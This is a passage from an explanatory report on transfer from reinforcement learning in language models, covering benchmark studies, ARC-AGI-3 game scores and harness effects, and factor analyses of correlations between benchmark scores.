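Some of the largest gains probably come from learning to present an answer. Li and colleagues' starting model solved 0.27% of a set of logic puzzles called Zebra puzzles. It solved 21.46% after training on competition mathematics, 21.11% after training on a number game, and 31.24% after training on programming. It is hard to think of a logical skill that all three teach so well. A version of the same model that had already learned to follow instructions solved 31.50% before any reinforcement learning, and mathematics training lowered this slightly, to 29.66%. So the first model probably already had much of the ability needed to solve such puzzles but rarely gave an answer that the marking program could read.

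The choice of starting model may also explain much of the disagreement over transfer to programming. The scores below are from HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics.

| Starting model | Study | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 8 billion parameters | Yin and colleagues | 32.9% | 87.2% |
| Qwen3, 4 billion parameters | Yin and colleagues | 58.5% | 82.9% |
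| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | Li and colleagues | 70.1% | 82.0% |
| The same, after instruction training | Li and colleagues | 82.9% | 78.1% |

All four models end up at around 80% or a little higher. The lower a model's starting score, the more it gained, and the model that started highest got worse. The 8-billion-parameter model is very unlikely to have been so much worse at programming than the smaller model from the same family. More likely, mathematics training taught these models to finish an answer and format it correctly, which helped only those that had not yet learned to do so.

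Losses can have the same cause. Li and colleagues report that mathematics training harmed the programming of their 7-billion-parameter model, but they averaged two tests. The score on HumanEval rose by 12 points, while the score on MBPP, which also asks for short Python programs, fell by 26. The MBPP prompts contained three worked examples and the HumanEval prompts none, so the model may have become worse at following the layout of examples while its programming stayed intact. Li and colleagues also found that scores dropped severely when the layout of the test prompt differed from the one used in training. Similarly, when Yin and colleagues had a model imitate mathematics solutions, its score on a test of difficult science questions fell from 43.4% to 10.1%. Guessing among the four options would give about 25%, so many of its answers must have been unfinished or unreadable.

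Stojanovski and colleagues rewarded their models for correct formatting as well as correct answers, and rewards rose sharply at the start as the models learned the format. Their reported scores count only correct answers, but the marking program still has to be able to find an answer to count it. Training on games raised the algebra score by 21.8 points, even though the models barely learned to play. In a related test, practice on some games raised the score on an unfamiliar one from zero to only 3.3%. The algebra gain therefore can't have come from skill at games. In GlyphBench, the model may have improved because it ran out of room less often. Before training, 22.6% of its answers hit the length limit, compared with 6.5% after training on games. That drop is more than large enough to account for the whole 7.4-point gain, although Creus Castanyer and colleagues do not establish the cause.

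Presentation can't explain all of the gain, however. Yin and colleagues sorted the errors on MATH500 and found that only 1.8% of the starting model's answers had sound reasoning in the wrong format. Training on chat reduced reasoning errors from 26.6% to 20.0%, which accounts for most of the gain.

Better reasoning might still mean that the model uses skills it already had more reliably. The speed of the gains suggests this. Yin and colleagues got nearly two thirds of the MATH500 gain, and all of the HumanEval gain, from about 1,000 chat requests, which seems too few to teach much mathematics or programming. One way to test this is to give the starting model many attempts at each problem, since a skill it has but rarely uses should show up eventually. On this test, the training appears to have added something the starting model lacked. Yin and colleagues' trained models stayed ahead of the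 starting model for every number of attempts up to 32, as did the models Maniparambil and colleagues trained, on their hard problems. But 32 attempts is not many, and a model that stops after three steps may fail every time on a problem it could solve by working longer.

Another possible explanation is that test questions leaked into the pretraining data, and training helped the model recall memorised answers. This might be why training on Stojanovski and colleagues' generated mathematics problems raised a Qwen model's score on the MATH benchmark by 9.7 points and a similar Llama model's by only 1.1. The same gap would appear if the Qwen model had better mathematics pretraining. Leakage is unlikely to explain the Reasoning Gym results, because programs generate those problems afresh.

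There is also little sign that larger models transfer more. Tan and colleagues ran each of their experiments three times on models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, and the results for programming and science stayed flat at every size. On logic puzzles, the larger models got worse, especially the one with 14 billion parameters. Yin and colleagues found much the same pattern at 4 and 8 billion parameters. However, these models are all much smaller than the leading ones, and none was trained on nearly as wide a range of tasks as frontier developers use.

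Most of these gains count as transfer, but the models seem to have carried over mainly working habits, such as checking their work, continuing for long enough and giving a clear final answer, which they then applied to knowledge from pretraining. A model can acquire these habits only once, and frontier models already have them, so the largest gains in these studies are a poor guide to how much frontier models would gain from reinforcement learning in another domain.

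### Do frontier developers buy breadth or get it by transfer?

Frontier developers run reinforcement learning on many kinds of task at once. Outsiders can't see the details, and they disagree about what this training achieves.

Several prominent observers think developers are broadening their models' abilities one domain at a time. Andrew Ng, the founder of the education company DeepLearning.AI, wrote in his newsletter in December 2025 that improving language models is more piecemeal than most people realise. To make a model good at a kind of work, engineers have to prepare data or build a training environment for it. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, argued in his *2025 LLM Year in Review* that developers build training environments similar to the benchmarks they want to do well on, which leaves models very good at some tasks and weak at others.

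In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel pointed out that an industry now supplies environments that teach models to use a web browser or build a financial model in a spreadsheet. People don't need a special course for every program they use at work. If models were about to learn on the job as people do, he argued, there would be little point in training these skills in beforehand, and if they aren't, human-level AI is not close. One reply is that teaching a common skill once is more efficient than having every copy of a model learn it separately. Patel accepted this for tools such as browsers, but thought that most jobs depend on skills specific to one company or situation, which nobody can teach models in advance.

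Mechanize, a company that builds training environments for AI developers, made the opposing case in *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL* (2025). (Its co-founder Matthew Barnett also worked on the Pythia study of pretraining and transfer.) Mechanize agreed that models trained by reinforcement learning generalised poorly at the time, but compared them to language models before GPT-3, which developers had to fine-tune separately for each task. It attributed GPT-3's in-context learning to the size and variety of its training text, and expected reinforcement learning in thousands of varied environments to have the same effect. It estimated that DeepSeek-R1, an early reasoning model, had trained on about 600,000 mathematics problems, which would take a person about six years of non-stop work at five minutes each. Mechanize thought that a GPT-3 moment might need about 10,000 years' worth of tasks.

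Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, made a similar comparison on Patel's podcast in February 2026. He said that early language models were trained on narrow collections of text and generalised badly, and that models generalised broadly only once they were trained on text from across the internet. He saw reinforcement learning following the same path, from mathematics contests to programming and then to many other tasks, and said the aim was not to cover every skill. Mechanize and Anthropic both have a commercial interest in this view.

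Mechanize accepted much of Ng, Karpathy and Patel's description of how developers were improving models in 2025. The two sides differ over whether a large enough increase in variety will change it. Results from Raventós and colleagues' arithmetic puzzles and AdA's simulated world suggest that enough variety can have this effect within one family of tasks, but office work, laboratory science and mathematics may not belong to a single family.

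The experiments on language models offer some support to each side. General-Reasoner's training on many subjects gave it no advantage in conversation, which suggests that training on varied checkable questions doesn't improve qualities the reward doesn't measure. But training on both of Xie and colleagues' games worked better than training on one, and a model trained on 100 text games did at least as well on reasoning problems as one trained on mathematics when answers could be long. None of these studies varied the number of domains widely, though, and the only games on which Creus Castanyer and colleagues tested their model were new instances of the 100 it was trained on.

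A direct test would start with several copies of one model that already reasons at length and formats its answers well. Researchers would give each copy the same total amount of reinforcement learning, spread over 1, 10, 100 or 1,000 domains, then test them all on a domain that none had trained on. If the training helps only in the domains it covers, scores on the new domain should stay about the same regardless of how many domains a copy trained on. If Mechanize and Amodei are right, scores should start to rise once the training is varied enough.

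## Tests on unfamiliar games: general-purpose models, specialised learners and people

Researchers can test for transfer by giving a finished model a game that is probably new to it, instead of retraining a frontier model on 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 domains. They can then compare the model with people and with learners like DQN, which start with no knowledge. If the general-purpose model needs far less practice than learners like DQN, something it learned in training must be helping.

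### People, language models and specialists on the same games

*Reason to Play* (Botos, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) made the closest comparison of this kind. It used records of 32 adults who had played small grid games in a brain scanner. Each person played six games of nine levels, with 60 seconds per level. The objects were coloured squares, and nobody told the players what the colours meant or how to win. In Bait, for example, the player has to push boxes into holes to get across, then take a key to a door. Later levels introduce new objects, so players have to keep learning.

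Eight language models from the DeepSeek and Qwen families played the same games, as did three specialised learners:

- DDQN, a relative of DQN, starts from random weights and learns from rewards.
- EfficientZero also starts from random weights but, like MuZero, learns to predict the consequences of its moves and searches ahead.
- EMPA, a Bayesian agent, starts with every kind of rule that the games' programming language allows. It works out which rules best fit what it has seen and plans by simulating them.

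The language models learned only in context. At each step the game software listed the objects by colour and position, and the model replied with a move. The whole exchange, including the model's written reasoning, stayed in its input.

In one recorded run, DeepSeek V3.2 played a game called Zelda with a prompt that explained nothing about the rules. It couldn't tell which object it controlled until it pressed "up" and the dark blue square moved up one cell. Green was 8 steps away and orange 15, so it planned to visit green first. After about 33 steps it stepped onto green while carrying orange, and the level ended in a win. The model inferred that the goal was to bring orange (the key) to green (the door). Later it touched a gold square and died. It wrote that gold sounds like treasure, but that this gold was probably an enemy.

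To compare learning speeds, Botos and colleagues counted the steps each player took to win a level for the first time. They then measured how far a learner's step counts were from people's, on a logarithmic scale:

$$d = \int_0^1 \left| \ln a(u) - \ln h(u) \right| du$$

Here $a(u)$ is the number of steps within which the learner achieved a fraction $u$ of its first wins, and $h(u)$ is the same for people. The formula lines up both sets of wins from quickest to slowest and averages the gaps. Suppose people's wins took 40, 70 and 120 steps and the learner's took 80, 140 and 240. Each of the learner's wins took twice as many steps as the matching human win, so the distance is $\ln 2$, or about 0.69.

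| Player | Distance from people | Levels solved |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0 | 75% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.28 | at most 55% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | below 0.49 | 65% |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 0.65 | 59% |
| EMPA | 0.49 | 64% |
| DDQN | 3.07 | 28% |

EfficientZero's distance was 3.22, counting its practice on three easier warm-up levels per game. If the distances use natural logarithms, which fit the reported step counts, 0.28 corresponds to a typical ratio of about 1.3 and 3.07 to about 22. In Zelda, the median number of steps to a first win was 62 for people, 49 for DeepSeek V3.2 and 23,940 for DDQN. Poor settings are unlikely to explain DDQN's result, because Botos and colleagues tried 256 configurations for each game.

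The distance covers only levels that a player won, so DeepSeek V4-Pro could come closest to people in speed while solving no more than 55% of the levels. A model had to win a level twice in a row to reach the next one, so a single hard level could lower its solve rate by keeping it from all the later ones. A table in the paper's appendix apparently counts only the levels each player reached, and it shows DeepSeek V3.2 solving 87% and people 76%. Whether the best model did slightly worse or slightly better than people therefore depends on how one treats the levels it didn't reach.

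EMPA solved almost as many levels as the best language model. EMPA's designers had built in knowledge of what kinds of rule could exist, which is much of what a player needs to know about an unfamiliar grid game. The language models got their prior knowledge from pretraining, and the two deep-RL agents started with none. The comparison therefore tests sources of prior knowledge as much as methods of learning.

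The language models also had some help. They received a list of coordinates, so they didn't have to interpret a picture, and they had no time limit on their thinking. For the main results, the prompt also described how grid games usually work and gave hints about discovering rules. When Botos and colleagues switched off written reasoning, so that the input contained only past positions and moves, DeepSeek V3.2 solved 18% of the levels instead of 65%.

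Models sometimes won a level without understanding it. After their first win on a level, people needed a median of 32 steps for each further win, while the language models' medians ranged from 45 to 88. Some models repeated the moves of their first win exactly, including detours, even when they had described a shorter route in their reasoning. The smaller ones did this even on levels where other creatures had moved to new positions. Larger Qwen models repeated their winning moves less often, and the DeepSeek models almost never did.

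Botos and colleagues also fed the models records of the human games and used the models' internal activity to predict the activity in the players' brain scans. The correlations reached only 0.07 to 0.10 in the visual areas, but those for the best deep-RL agent stayed below 0.015, even though it had trained on these games. Networks with the same design as the language models but random weights did more than six times worse than the trained versions. So pretraining on other material had given the models a way of representing these grids that partly matches people's. This does not show that models and people plan alike, because the models made no moves in this test.

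### How ARC-AGI-3 scores learning

The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, did more to make its games unfamiliar. Its paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes 135 games, each on a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. The player has at most five keys, an undo button and the option of clicking on a cell. Players get no instructions and are not told the goal. The designers avoided resemblance to existing video games and ruled out letters, numbers and conventions such as green for "go". Players can rely only on basic knowledge, such as that objects persist, fall and bounce. The designers also compared the games with one another, and considered two games too similar if a single program could solve both with half the code of two separate programs.

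Only 25 of the games are public. The foundation uses 55 private ones to test commercial models and another 55 for a competition. The private games are harder and mostly work differently from the public ones, so practice on the public set should be of limited use.

The score follows Chollet's view of intelligence as efficient learning, with efficiency measured in actions. If the median person who finished a level needed $h$ actions and the model needed $a$, the model's score for that level is

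$$S = \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

A model that takes twice as many actions as the person scores 25%, and one that takes ten times as many scores 1%. Using fewer actions than the person earns a small bonus, which can only make up for losses on other levels of the same game. Only moves in the game count as actions, so thinking doesn't lower the score.

Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first has a weight of 1 and the last a weight of 5, out of a total of 15. A model that finishes the first three levels in as many actions as a human scores (1 + 2 + 3) / 15, or 40%. If it needs twice as many actions on each, it scores 10%. To limit costs, the testers stop a model once it has used five times as many actions as a human on a level.

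Ten people tried each game, and the designers kept it if at least two of them finished every level. The foundation's statement that people can solve 100% of the games therefore does not mean that a typical person can finish them all. OpenAI, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), estimated from records of play that the average tester scored 48% on the public games.

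### From 0.5% to 62.7% in six months

In March 2026 no leading model reached 1% on ARC-AGI-3. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported the first scores, with Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro ahead at 0.37%. The human baseline for those scores was the second-best of ten people. The foundation later changed the baseline to the median finisher and rescored the models, which put Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 first with 0.50%. The scores below are for the private games under the standard test conditions.

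| 2026 | Model | Developer | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | 0.50% |
| May | GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0.43% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7.8% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 30.2% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 62.7% |

Some of the failures in the spring were negative transfer, in which earlier learning interferes with a new task, as when a Spanish speaker makes mistakes in French by following Spanish rules. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 records of play and found that the models often mistook a new game for one they knew, such as Tetris, Frogger, Sokoban or Breakout, and wasted actions testing the wrong game's rules. GPT-5.5, for example, mistook a game about combining keys for Breakout.

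The models also drew false conclusions from success. In one game, Claude Opus 4.7 wrongly inferred that a click teleported its character, but the first level was easy enough that it still finished in 37 actions. The second level required matching shapes and pushing objects, and the model kept clicking on the targets and never recovered. More often, a model correctly identified what a key did but not what it was for. In a painting game, for example, Opus 4.7 found the keys for turning and dipping a bucket, but never combined them to copy the target pattern.

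By July, models were solving whole games. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reported that Claude Opus 5 solved five games that no model had solved before, four of them at or above human level. Opus 5 translated some puzzles into algebra and wrote its own equations for reflections. ARC Prize attributed its lead to stronger logical reasoning.

The scoring formula makes the rise look somewhat steeper than the underlying improvement. A model that finishes every level scores 25% if it takes twice as many actions as people, and 63% if it takes 26% more. But a model that cannot finish levels scores close to zero however few actions it takes, so most of the progress from March to September must have come from models working out games they previously could not.

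### What a harness lets a model remember

In July OpenAI investigated why GPT-5.6 Sol, which had completed the video game Pokémon FireRed, did so badly on simple puzzles. It found that the standard harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could still see its past moves and the brief notes it had written, but it had to work out the game again at each turn. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the oldest part disappeared as well.

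OpenAI reran the model on the public games with two settings from its own products. One keeps the model's private reasoning between actions. The other, compaction, summarises the older part of a long conversation instead of deleting it. The score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compared this score with Claude Opus 5's 30.2%, but OpenAI's figure is for the public games, which are easier than the private ones used for Opus 5.

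ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra on the private games with two harnesses and published the results in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. With the standard harness, Astra could carry forward the notes it wrote. The second harness, called the Provider Adapter, preserved Astra's private reasoning and used compaction. The table's rows show how much reasoning the testers asked for before each move.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
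|---|---|---|
| maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |

More reasoning usually went with a higher score under the standard harness but made hardly any difference with the Provider Adapter. The lowest score with the adapter was 34 points above the best with the standard harness. If the model did no private reasoning in the "none" run, there was no reasoning to preserve, so most of the gain must have come from better handling of the game's history.

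The weights were identical in both columns, and the adapter contained no information about the games. It changed how much Astra could keep of what it had learned while playing. A person who could keep only a page of notes between moves would presumably do worse too. The 99.9% is therefore a fair measure of whether Astra can learn an unfamiliar game, but not of how much better it is than earlier models. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness. The like-for-like comparison is between Astra's 62.7% and Sol's 7.8%.

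Some harnesses contain knowledge about the games. One from Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but on another game the model scored 0% with or without it. The researchers had built the harness around three public games, and its strategies did not carry over to every other game. The Decoder reports that Chollet rejects harnesses that are built for the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format, but accepts general settings that every customer can use. The Next Web reports that Claude Opus 5 cleared every level with a harness built by Nvidia. How much this result reflects the model's own ability depends on what knowledge of the games Nvidia's engineers put into the harness.

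### Fewer actions than people

Before the launch, the foundation expected action efficiency to keep separating people from AI, because even a model that could solve a game would need much more exploration than a person. ARC Prize acknowledges that this was wrong. With the Provider Adapter and maximum reasoning, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels, and on average about half as many. Brute-force programs still need many more actions than people. Frontier models' results are more all-or-nothing, and a model that has worked out the rules usually plays about as efficiently as a person.

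By Chollet's definition, this is strong evidence of intelligence, at least within this range of tasks, because Astra needed less experience than people to reach the same skill. The measure leaves out expense and prior knowledge. The 99.9% run cost 18,817 dollars, or about 340 dollars per game, while the foundation paid its human testers about 13 dollars per attempted game, plus 5 dollars for each one they completed. The designers removed letters and cultural symbols so that neither people nor machines would have an advantage, but a model trained on millions of puzzles and programs may know far more than a person about how such games usually work.

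Astra's notes suggest that its training in programming and mathematics was useful. It invented a compact notation for each game to record positions, the effects of controls and the next few steps of a plan. In a separate test, researchers let it run its own code. For a maze game with guards, it first wrote a program to find routes, then added others for combat and for predicting the guards' patrols, and compared their predictions with what happened on the screen. It had no such tools in the two harnesses above, so this result reflects both the model and its tools. Using programming skills to master a new game is a plausible case of transfer, but nobody has trained a version of Astra without code for comparison.

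### Commercial games and 3D worlds

Commercial games are a different kind of test because their designers expect players to know a lot about the world and other games. In February, Ying and colleagues (2026) released *AI GameStore*, a set of 100 simplified versions of popular games from Apple's App Store and the games shop Steam. They tested seven leading models that accept images. On most of the games, even the best models scored less than 10% of the human average, and they had the most trouble with games that required memory, planning or learning how their world works. These models were from early 2026 and also scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3, so the results are probably a poor guide to the models of that autumn.

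Google DeepMind's SIMA 2, from November 2025, plays 3D games from the screen image with a virtual keyboard and mouse. It combines a Gemini model with training on recordings of people playing a range of games. DeepMind tested it on games outside that training, including the Viking survival game ASKA and a research version of Minecraft. SIMA 2 carried out more of the instructions than its predecessor but fewer than people did. DeepMind's explanation is that the agent reuses concepts, for example applying what it learned about mining in one game to harvesting in another. But the test measures whether the agent can follow instructions, which is easier than discovering a goal. Minecraft is also a doubtful example of an unfamiliar game for a Gemini model, since people have written so much about it on the web.

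The same doubt applies to sequels. OpenAI cites a run in which GPT-5.6 Sol won a randomly generated challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a card game released after the model's training data ended. The model can't have read about the final version, but its training data very likely included a lot about the first Slay the Spire.

### Chess and poker

Specialised programs remain far stronger than general-purpose models at familiar games with decades or centuries of accumulated expertise. *ChessArena* (2025) tested 13 language models in more than 800 games of chess. None could beat Maia-1100, a program that imitates amateur players of modest strength, and some lost to an opponent that chose its moves at random. After fine-tuning on chess, a small Qwen model performed nearly as well as much larger reasoning models.

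Kaggle, a Google company that runs machine-learning competitions, opened its Game Arena in August 2025 with a chess tournament for language models and later added poker. The models play one another, so the rankings show which is best but not how it compares with a specialised program. In chess the gap is very large, since programs such as Stockfish and AlphaZero are stronger than any human champion. In poker, the specialised program Pluribus beat professional players at six-player tables in 2019. The ChessArena results predate every model in the ARC-AGI-3 table. Newer models may well beat an amateur at chess, but matching Stockfish would take a much larger improvement.

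Language models do better at games they have never seen than at chess, which they have read about at length, probably because the tests measure different things. Nobody has practised an unfamiliar game, so the advantage goes to whoever learns fastest in the first few hundred moves. At the top level of chess, players need extensive practice and the ability to calculate far ahead. AlphaZero played millions of practice games, and a language model that writes out its reasoning examines only a small fraction of the lines of play that AlphaZero searches before each move. Prior knowledge speeds up early learning a great deal, but it does not replace this practice or search.

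### Were similar games in the training data?

If Astra's developers had trained it on thousands of similar puzzle games, its success would be partly due to that training. The foundation has reason to suspect that models were trained on tasks like those in its earlier benchmarks, which asked for patterns in coloured grids. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper describes a test in which Gemini 3 received grids of plain numbers and, in its reasoning, called 3 green and 6 magenta. Those are the correct colours for the earlier benchmarks, but the prompt had mentioned neither the colours nor the benchmark. Even if a test is kept secret, a developer can ask a model to invent similar tasks, solve them and check the answers, then train on the successful reasoning and repeat the process millions of times.

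The public ARC-AGI-3 games were released before the models that did well on the private ones. The Decoder notes that Anthropic developed Claude Opus 5 after the format was known, although there is no evidence that it trained on the actual games. Results from Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, give some support to the suspicion that it trained on similar ones. Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3. It wrote out the hidden rules of a puzzle with common mechanics before making a move, but scored below Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on similar games, but his test can't show what data Anthropic used.

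Even if developers did train on many similar games, the models must have learned more than a list of solutions, because the private games differ in their rules and goals and a player has to work out each one. That would still be transfer, but within a family of games rather than across domains, as with AdA. The foundation argued in its April paper that models reason well only in domains where they have extensive knowledge and training with checkable answers. Unless puzzle games had become such a domain by September, Astra's result shows that this view is wrong, or at least out of date. OpenAI could largely settle the question by describing Astra's training data.

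Success at these games may not predict success at open-ended work. In ARC-AGI-3, the same action in the same situation always has the same effect, every level has a definite winning state, and a failed attempt wastes only a few moves. A manager who has to improve a company's hiring gets slow and ambiguous feedback, can't start the year again, and may have to decide what counts as improvement. ARC Prize calls Astra's result on its test meaningful progress towards generalisation but says it is "not claiming that it is AGI", because the games are closed and lack the complexity of the real world.

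Astra's other results suggest that a huge gain on closed games can come with little change elsewhere. According to The Next Web, Astra initially scored 61 on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, which combines many tests. That was no better than the model it replaced. (The firm released a harder version of the index a day later.) Compared with its predecessor, Astra gained about 80 Elo points on a test of long knowledge-work projects, enough to win roughly 61% of comparisons, but lost about as many on a test of economically valuable tasks.

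## Correlations between test scores: is there one general ability?

GPT-6 Astra's big gain on ARC-AGI-3, with little change on other tests, is unusual. A model that beats its rivals in mathematics usually beats them in programming and general knowledge too. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed the same pattern in people's test results, and proposed that a single general intelligence, *g*, explained it. A similar general ability might explain the models' scores, and transfer might have produced it. But the pattern might simply reflect how much training each model has had.

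### How researchers look for a general factor

Suppose four models take three tests.

| Model | Mathematics | Programming | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| B | 40 | 60 | 20 |
| C | 60 | 40 | 60 |
| D | 80 | 80 | 80 |

A correlation of 1 means that two sets of scores rise together in perfect proportion, and 0 means that they have no such relation. Here mathematics correlates at 0.8 with both programming and reading, which correlate at 0.4 with each other.

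Principal component analysis replaces the three scores with weighted sums. The first component is the sum that differs most between models, with the squares of the weights adding up to 1 (otherwise larger weights would always win). For this table it is

$$G = 0.643\,M + 0.542\,P + 0.542\,R$$

where $M$, $P$ and $R$ are the scores in mathematics, programming and reading. The four models get 45, 69, 93 and 138. This one number accounts for 78% of the variance, the total variation in the table. The second component is the difference between programming and reading. It accounts for another 20%, mostly because B programs well and reads badly.

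Factor analysis is a close relative that assumes a hidden cause. With one factor, it treats each score as

$$z = l\,g + e$$

where $z$ is the model's score on a standard scale, $g$ is its general ability, $l$ is the test's loading (how strongly the test depends on $g$) and $e$ is everything specific to that test. A loading of 0.9 means that general ability accounts for 0.81, or 81%, of the variation in that test. Researchers can add further factors if one doesn't fit the data well.

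When there are few models, the first component can explain a high percentage of the variance by chance. To check for this, researchers shuffle each test's scores among the models, which destroys any real relation between the tests, and then repeat the analysis. Krakauer did this 10,000 times in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026). With seven models and five tests, the first component explained 58% or more of the variance in one of every twenty shuffles.

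### One factor or three?

*Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) analysed early models such as GPT-3. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2024) used a public leaderboard and removed near-copies, which cut the sample from 3,862 to 591 models. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) used scores collected by the testing firm Artificial Analysis.

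| Study | Models | Tests | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | three factors: 33%, 31% and 17% |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | general factor: 65.6% |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | one factor: 75% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | first component: 90% |

Ruan and colleagues (2024) also reduced benchmark scores to a few principal components, which they used to predict performance on other tasks. In an Oxford master's thesis, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) applied their method to 4,395 models and 19 reasoning and language tasks. When he left out one task at a time, the first component always explained at least 73% of the variance in scores.

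The research institute Epoch AI compared how pairs of benchmarks rank the models tested on both. The median correlation was 0.73 overall, 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. So a model's rank in mathematics predicts its rank in programming almost as well as it predicts its rank on another mathematics test. But some pairs had as few as five models in common, so individual correlations are unreliable.

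Burnell and colleagues are the exception. Their three factors correspond roughly to comprehension, reasoning and language modelling (how accurately a model predicts the next piece of text). Models trained to follow instructions tended to reason better (a correlation of 0.44) but to predict text worse (−0.50). The three factors fitted the scores rather poorly, as one might expect with 29 models, but a second statistical method produced much the same factors.

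The choice of tests probably explains part of the disagreement. A study can find a language-modelling factor only if it includes tests of text prediction, and the later studies mostly used question-and-answer benchmarks. Nine of Ilić and Gignac's twelve tests came from MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice questions. The average correlation between tests was 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 for people's scores on intelligence tests. Ilić and Gignac acknowledge that their tests covered a narrower range and included no spatial tasks, but point out that the verbal parts of a standard intelligence test correlate at only 0.55 to 0.60. They leave open whether their factor measures intelligence or achievement, meaning what a model has already learned. A single factor fitted their data badly, and they had to add a smaller one for knowledge and reading.

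### The Epoch Capabilities Index and "Claudiness"

The Epoch Capabilities Index uses a general factor to compare models that were tested on different benchmarks. New benchmarks replace old ones that have become too easy, so a model from 2023 and one from 2026 may have no test in common. Epoch AI combines 41 benchmarks into a single scale, using the results of models tested on several of them to estimate how difficult each one is.

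A standard curve from educational testing shows how such links work. In its simplest form, a model of ability $c$ gets this share of a test of difficulty $d$ right:

$$s = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(c - d)}}$$

Suppose model X scores 88% on an easy test and 27% on a hard one. On the curve, X's ability is 2 units above the easy test's difficulty and 1 unit below the hard test's, so the tests are 3 units apart. Model Y scores 50% on the easy test, so its ability equals that test's difficulty. Model Z scores 50% on the hard test. Z is therefore 3 units more able than Y, although they never took the same test.

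This calculation assumes that one number can describe a model. It would produce an index even if X were good at the easy test only because its developers had trained it on that subject. Accurate predictions from the index might therefore be evidence of a general ability, but the index's existence is not. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports that the scores predicted from a model's index value match its actual scores very well.

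The same article finds that the first component accounts for about half the variance in the data behind the index and has a positive weight for every benchmark. The second component is only just larger than chance would produce. Its weights are positive for tests of office work and computer use, and negative for tests of vision and very hard mathematics. The article calls it "Claudiness" because the five models that score highest on it are all versions of Anthropic's Claude, while the five lowest are all from OpenAI. It is the same kind of component as the difference between programming and reading in the table of models A to D.

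The article describes two worlds in which a general component would appear. In the "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so developers can only improve a model at everything at once. In the "contingent" world, each ability needs separate work, and developers work on all of them because their customers want them all. Claudiness is slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic concentrated on programming and computer use, and its models didn't become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a result. Epoch AI considers the money developers spend on specialised training data stronger evidence, though even this is compatible with a good deal of transfer.

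### How coverage alone produces a general factor

Models A to D could have got their scores without any transfer. Suppose that training examples help only in their own domain, that 1,000 examples give a score of 20%, and that every tenfold increase adds 20 points.

| Model | Mathematics examples | Programming examples | Reading examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| B | 10,000 | 100,000 | 1,000 |
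| C | 100,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| D | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |

These amounts of data produce exactly the scores in the first table, so the first component is again 78%. Deleting D's programming data would ruin its programming score but leave its mathematics score at 80%. In this case, the general component measures how much data the developers bought.

Transfer can also occur without affecting the correlations. If all four models had been trained on the same extra mathematics data, and this had raised each one's programming score by ten points, the correlations would not change. They depend only on how the models' scores differ from one another.

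Real models differ in ways that raise or lower all their scores together. For example, newer models tend to be better at everything. In Krakauer's data, release date alone accounts for 47% to 72% of the variance in scores on each of five tests. Epoch AI gives the example of a benchmark with results for models from a 2019 version of GPT-2 to 2025's Claude Opus 4.5. Models that far apart would rank in the same order on almost any test, so the benchmark correlates highly with others that cover as long a period.

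Developers also train on overlapping collections of web text, so a model that has learned more of this text will tend to do better on many subjects. They prepare their models for the benchmarks that customers look at. Test designers replace a benchmark when models get nearly everything right, and write new ones with current models in mind. These things happen less, if at all, with intelligence tests for people.

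Psychologists disagree about the cause of *g* in people for a similar reason. In 1916 Godfrey Thomson suggested that test scores could correlate because each test draws on many small abilities and any two tests share some of them. If language models work the same way, they could show some transfer without having a single general ability. For example, learning algebra would help a model with mathematics and physics but not with French.

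### Do the correlations survive among models of the same period?

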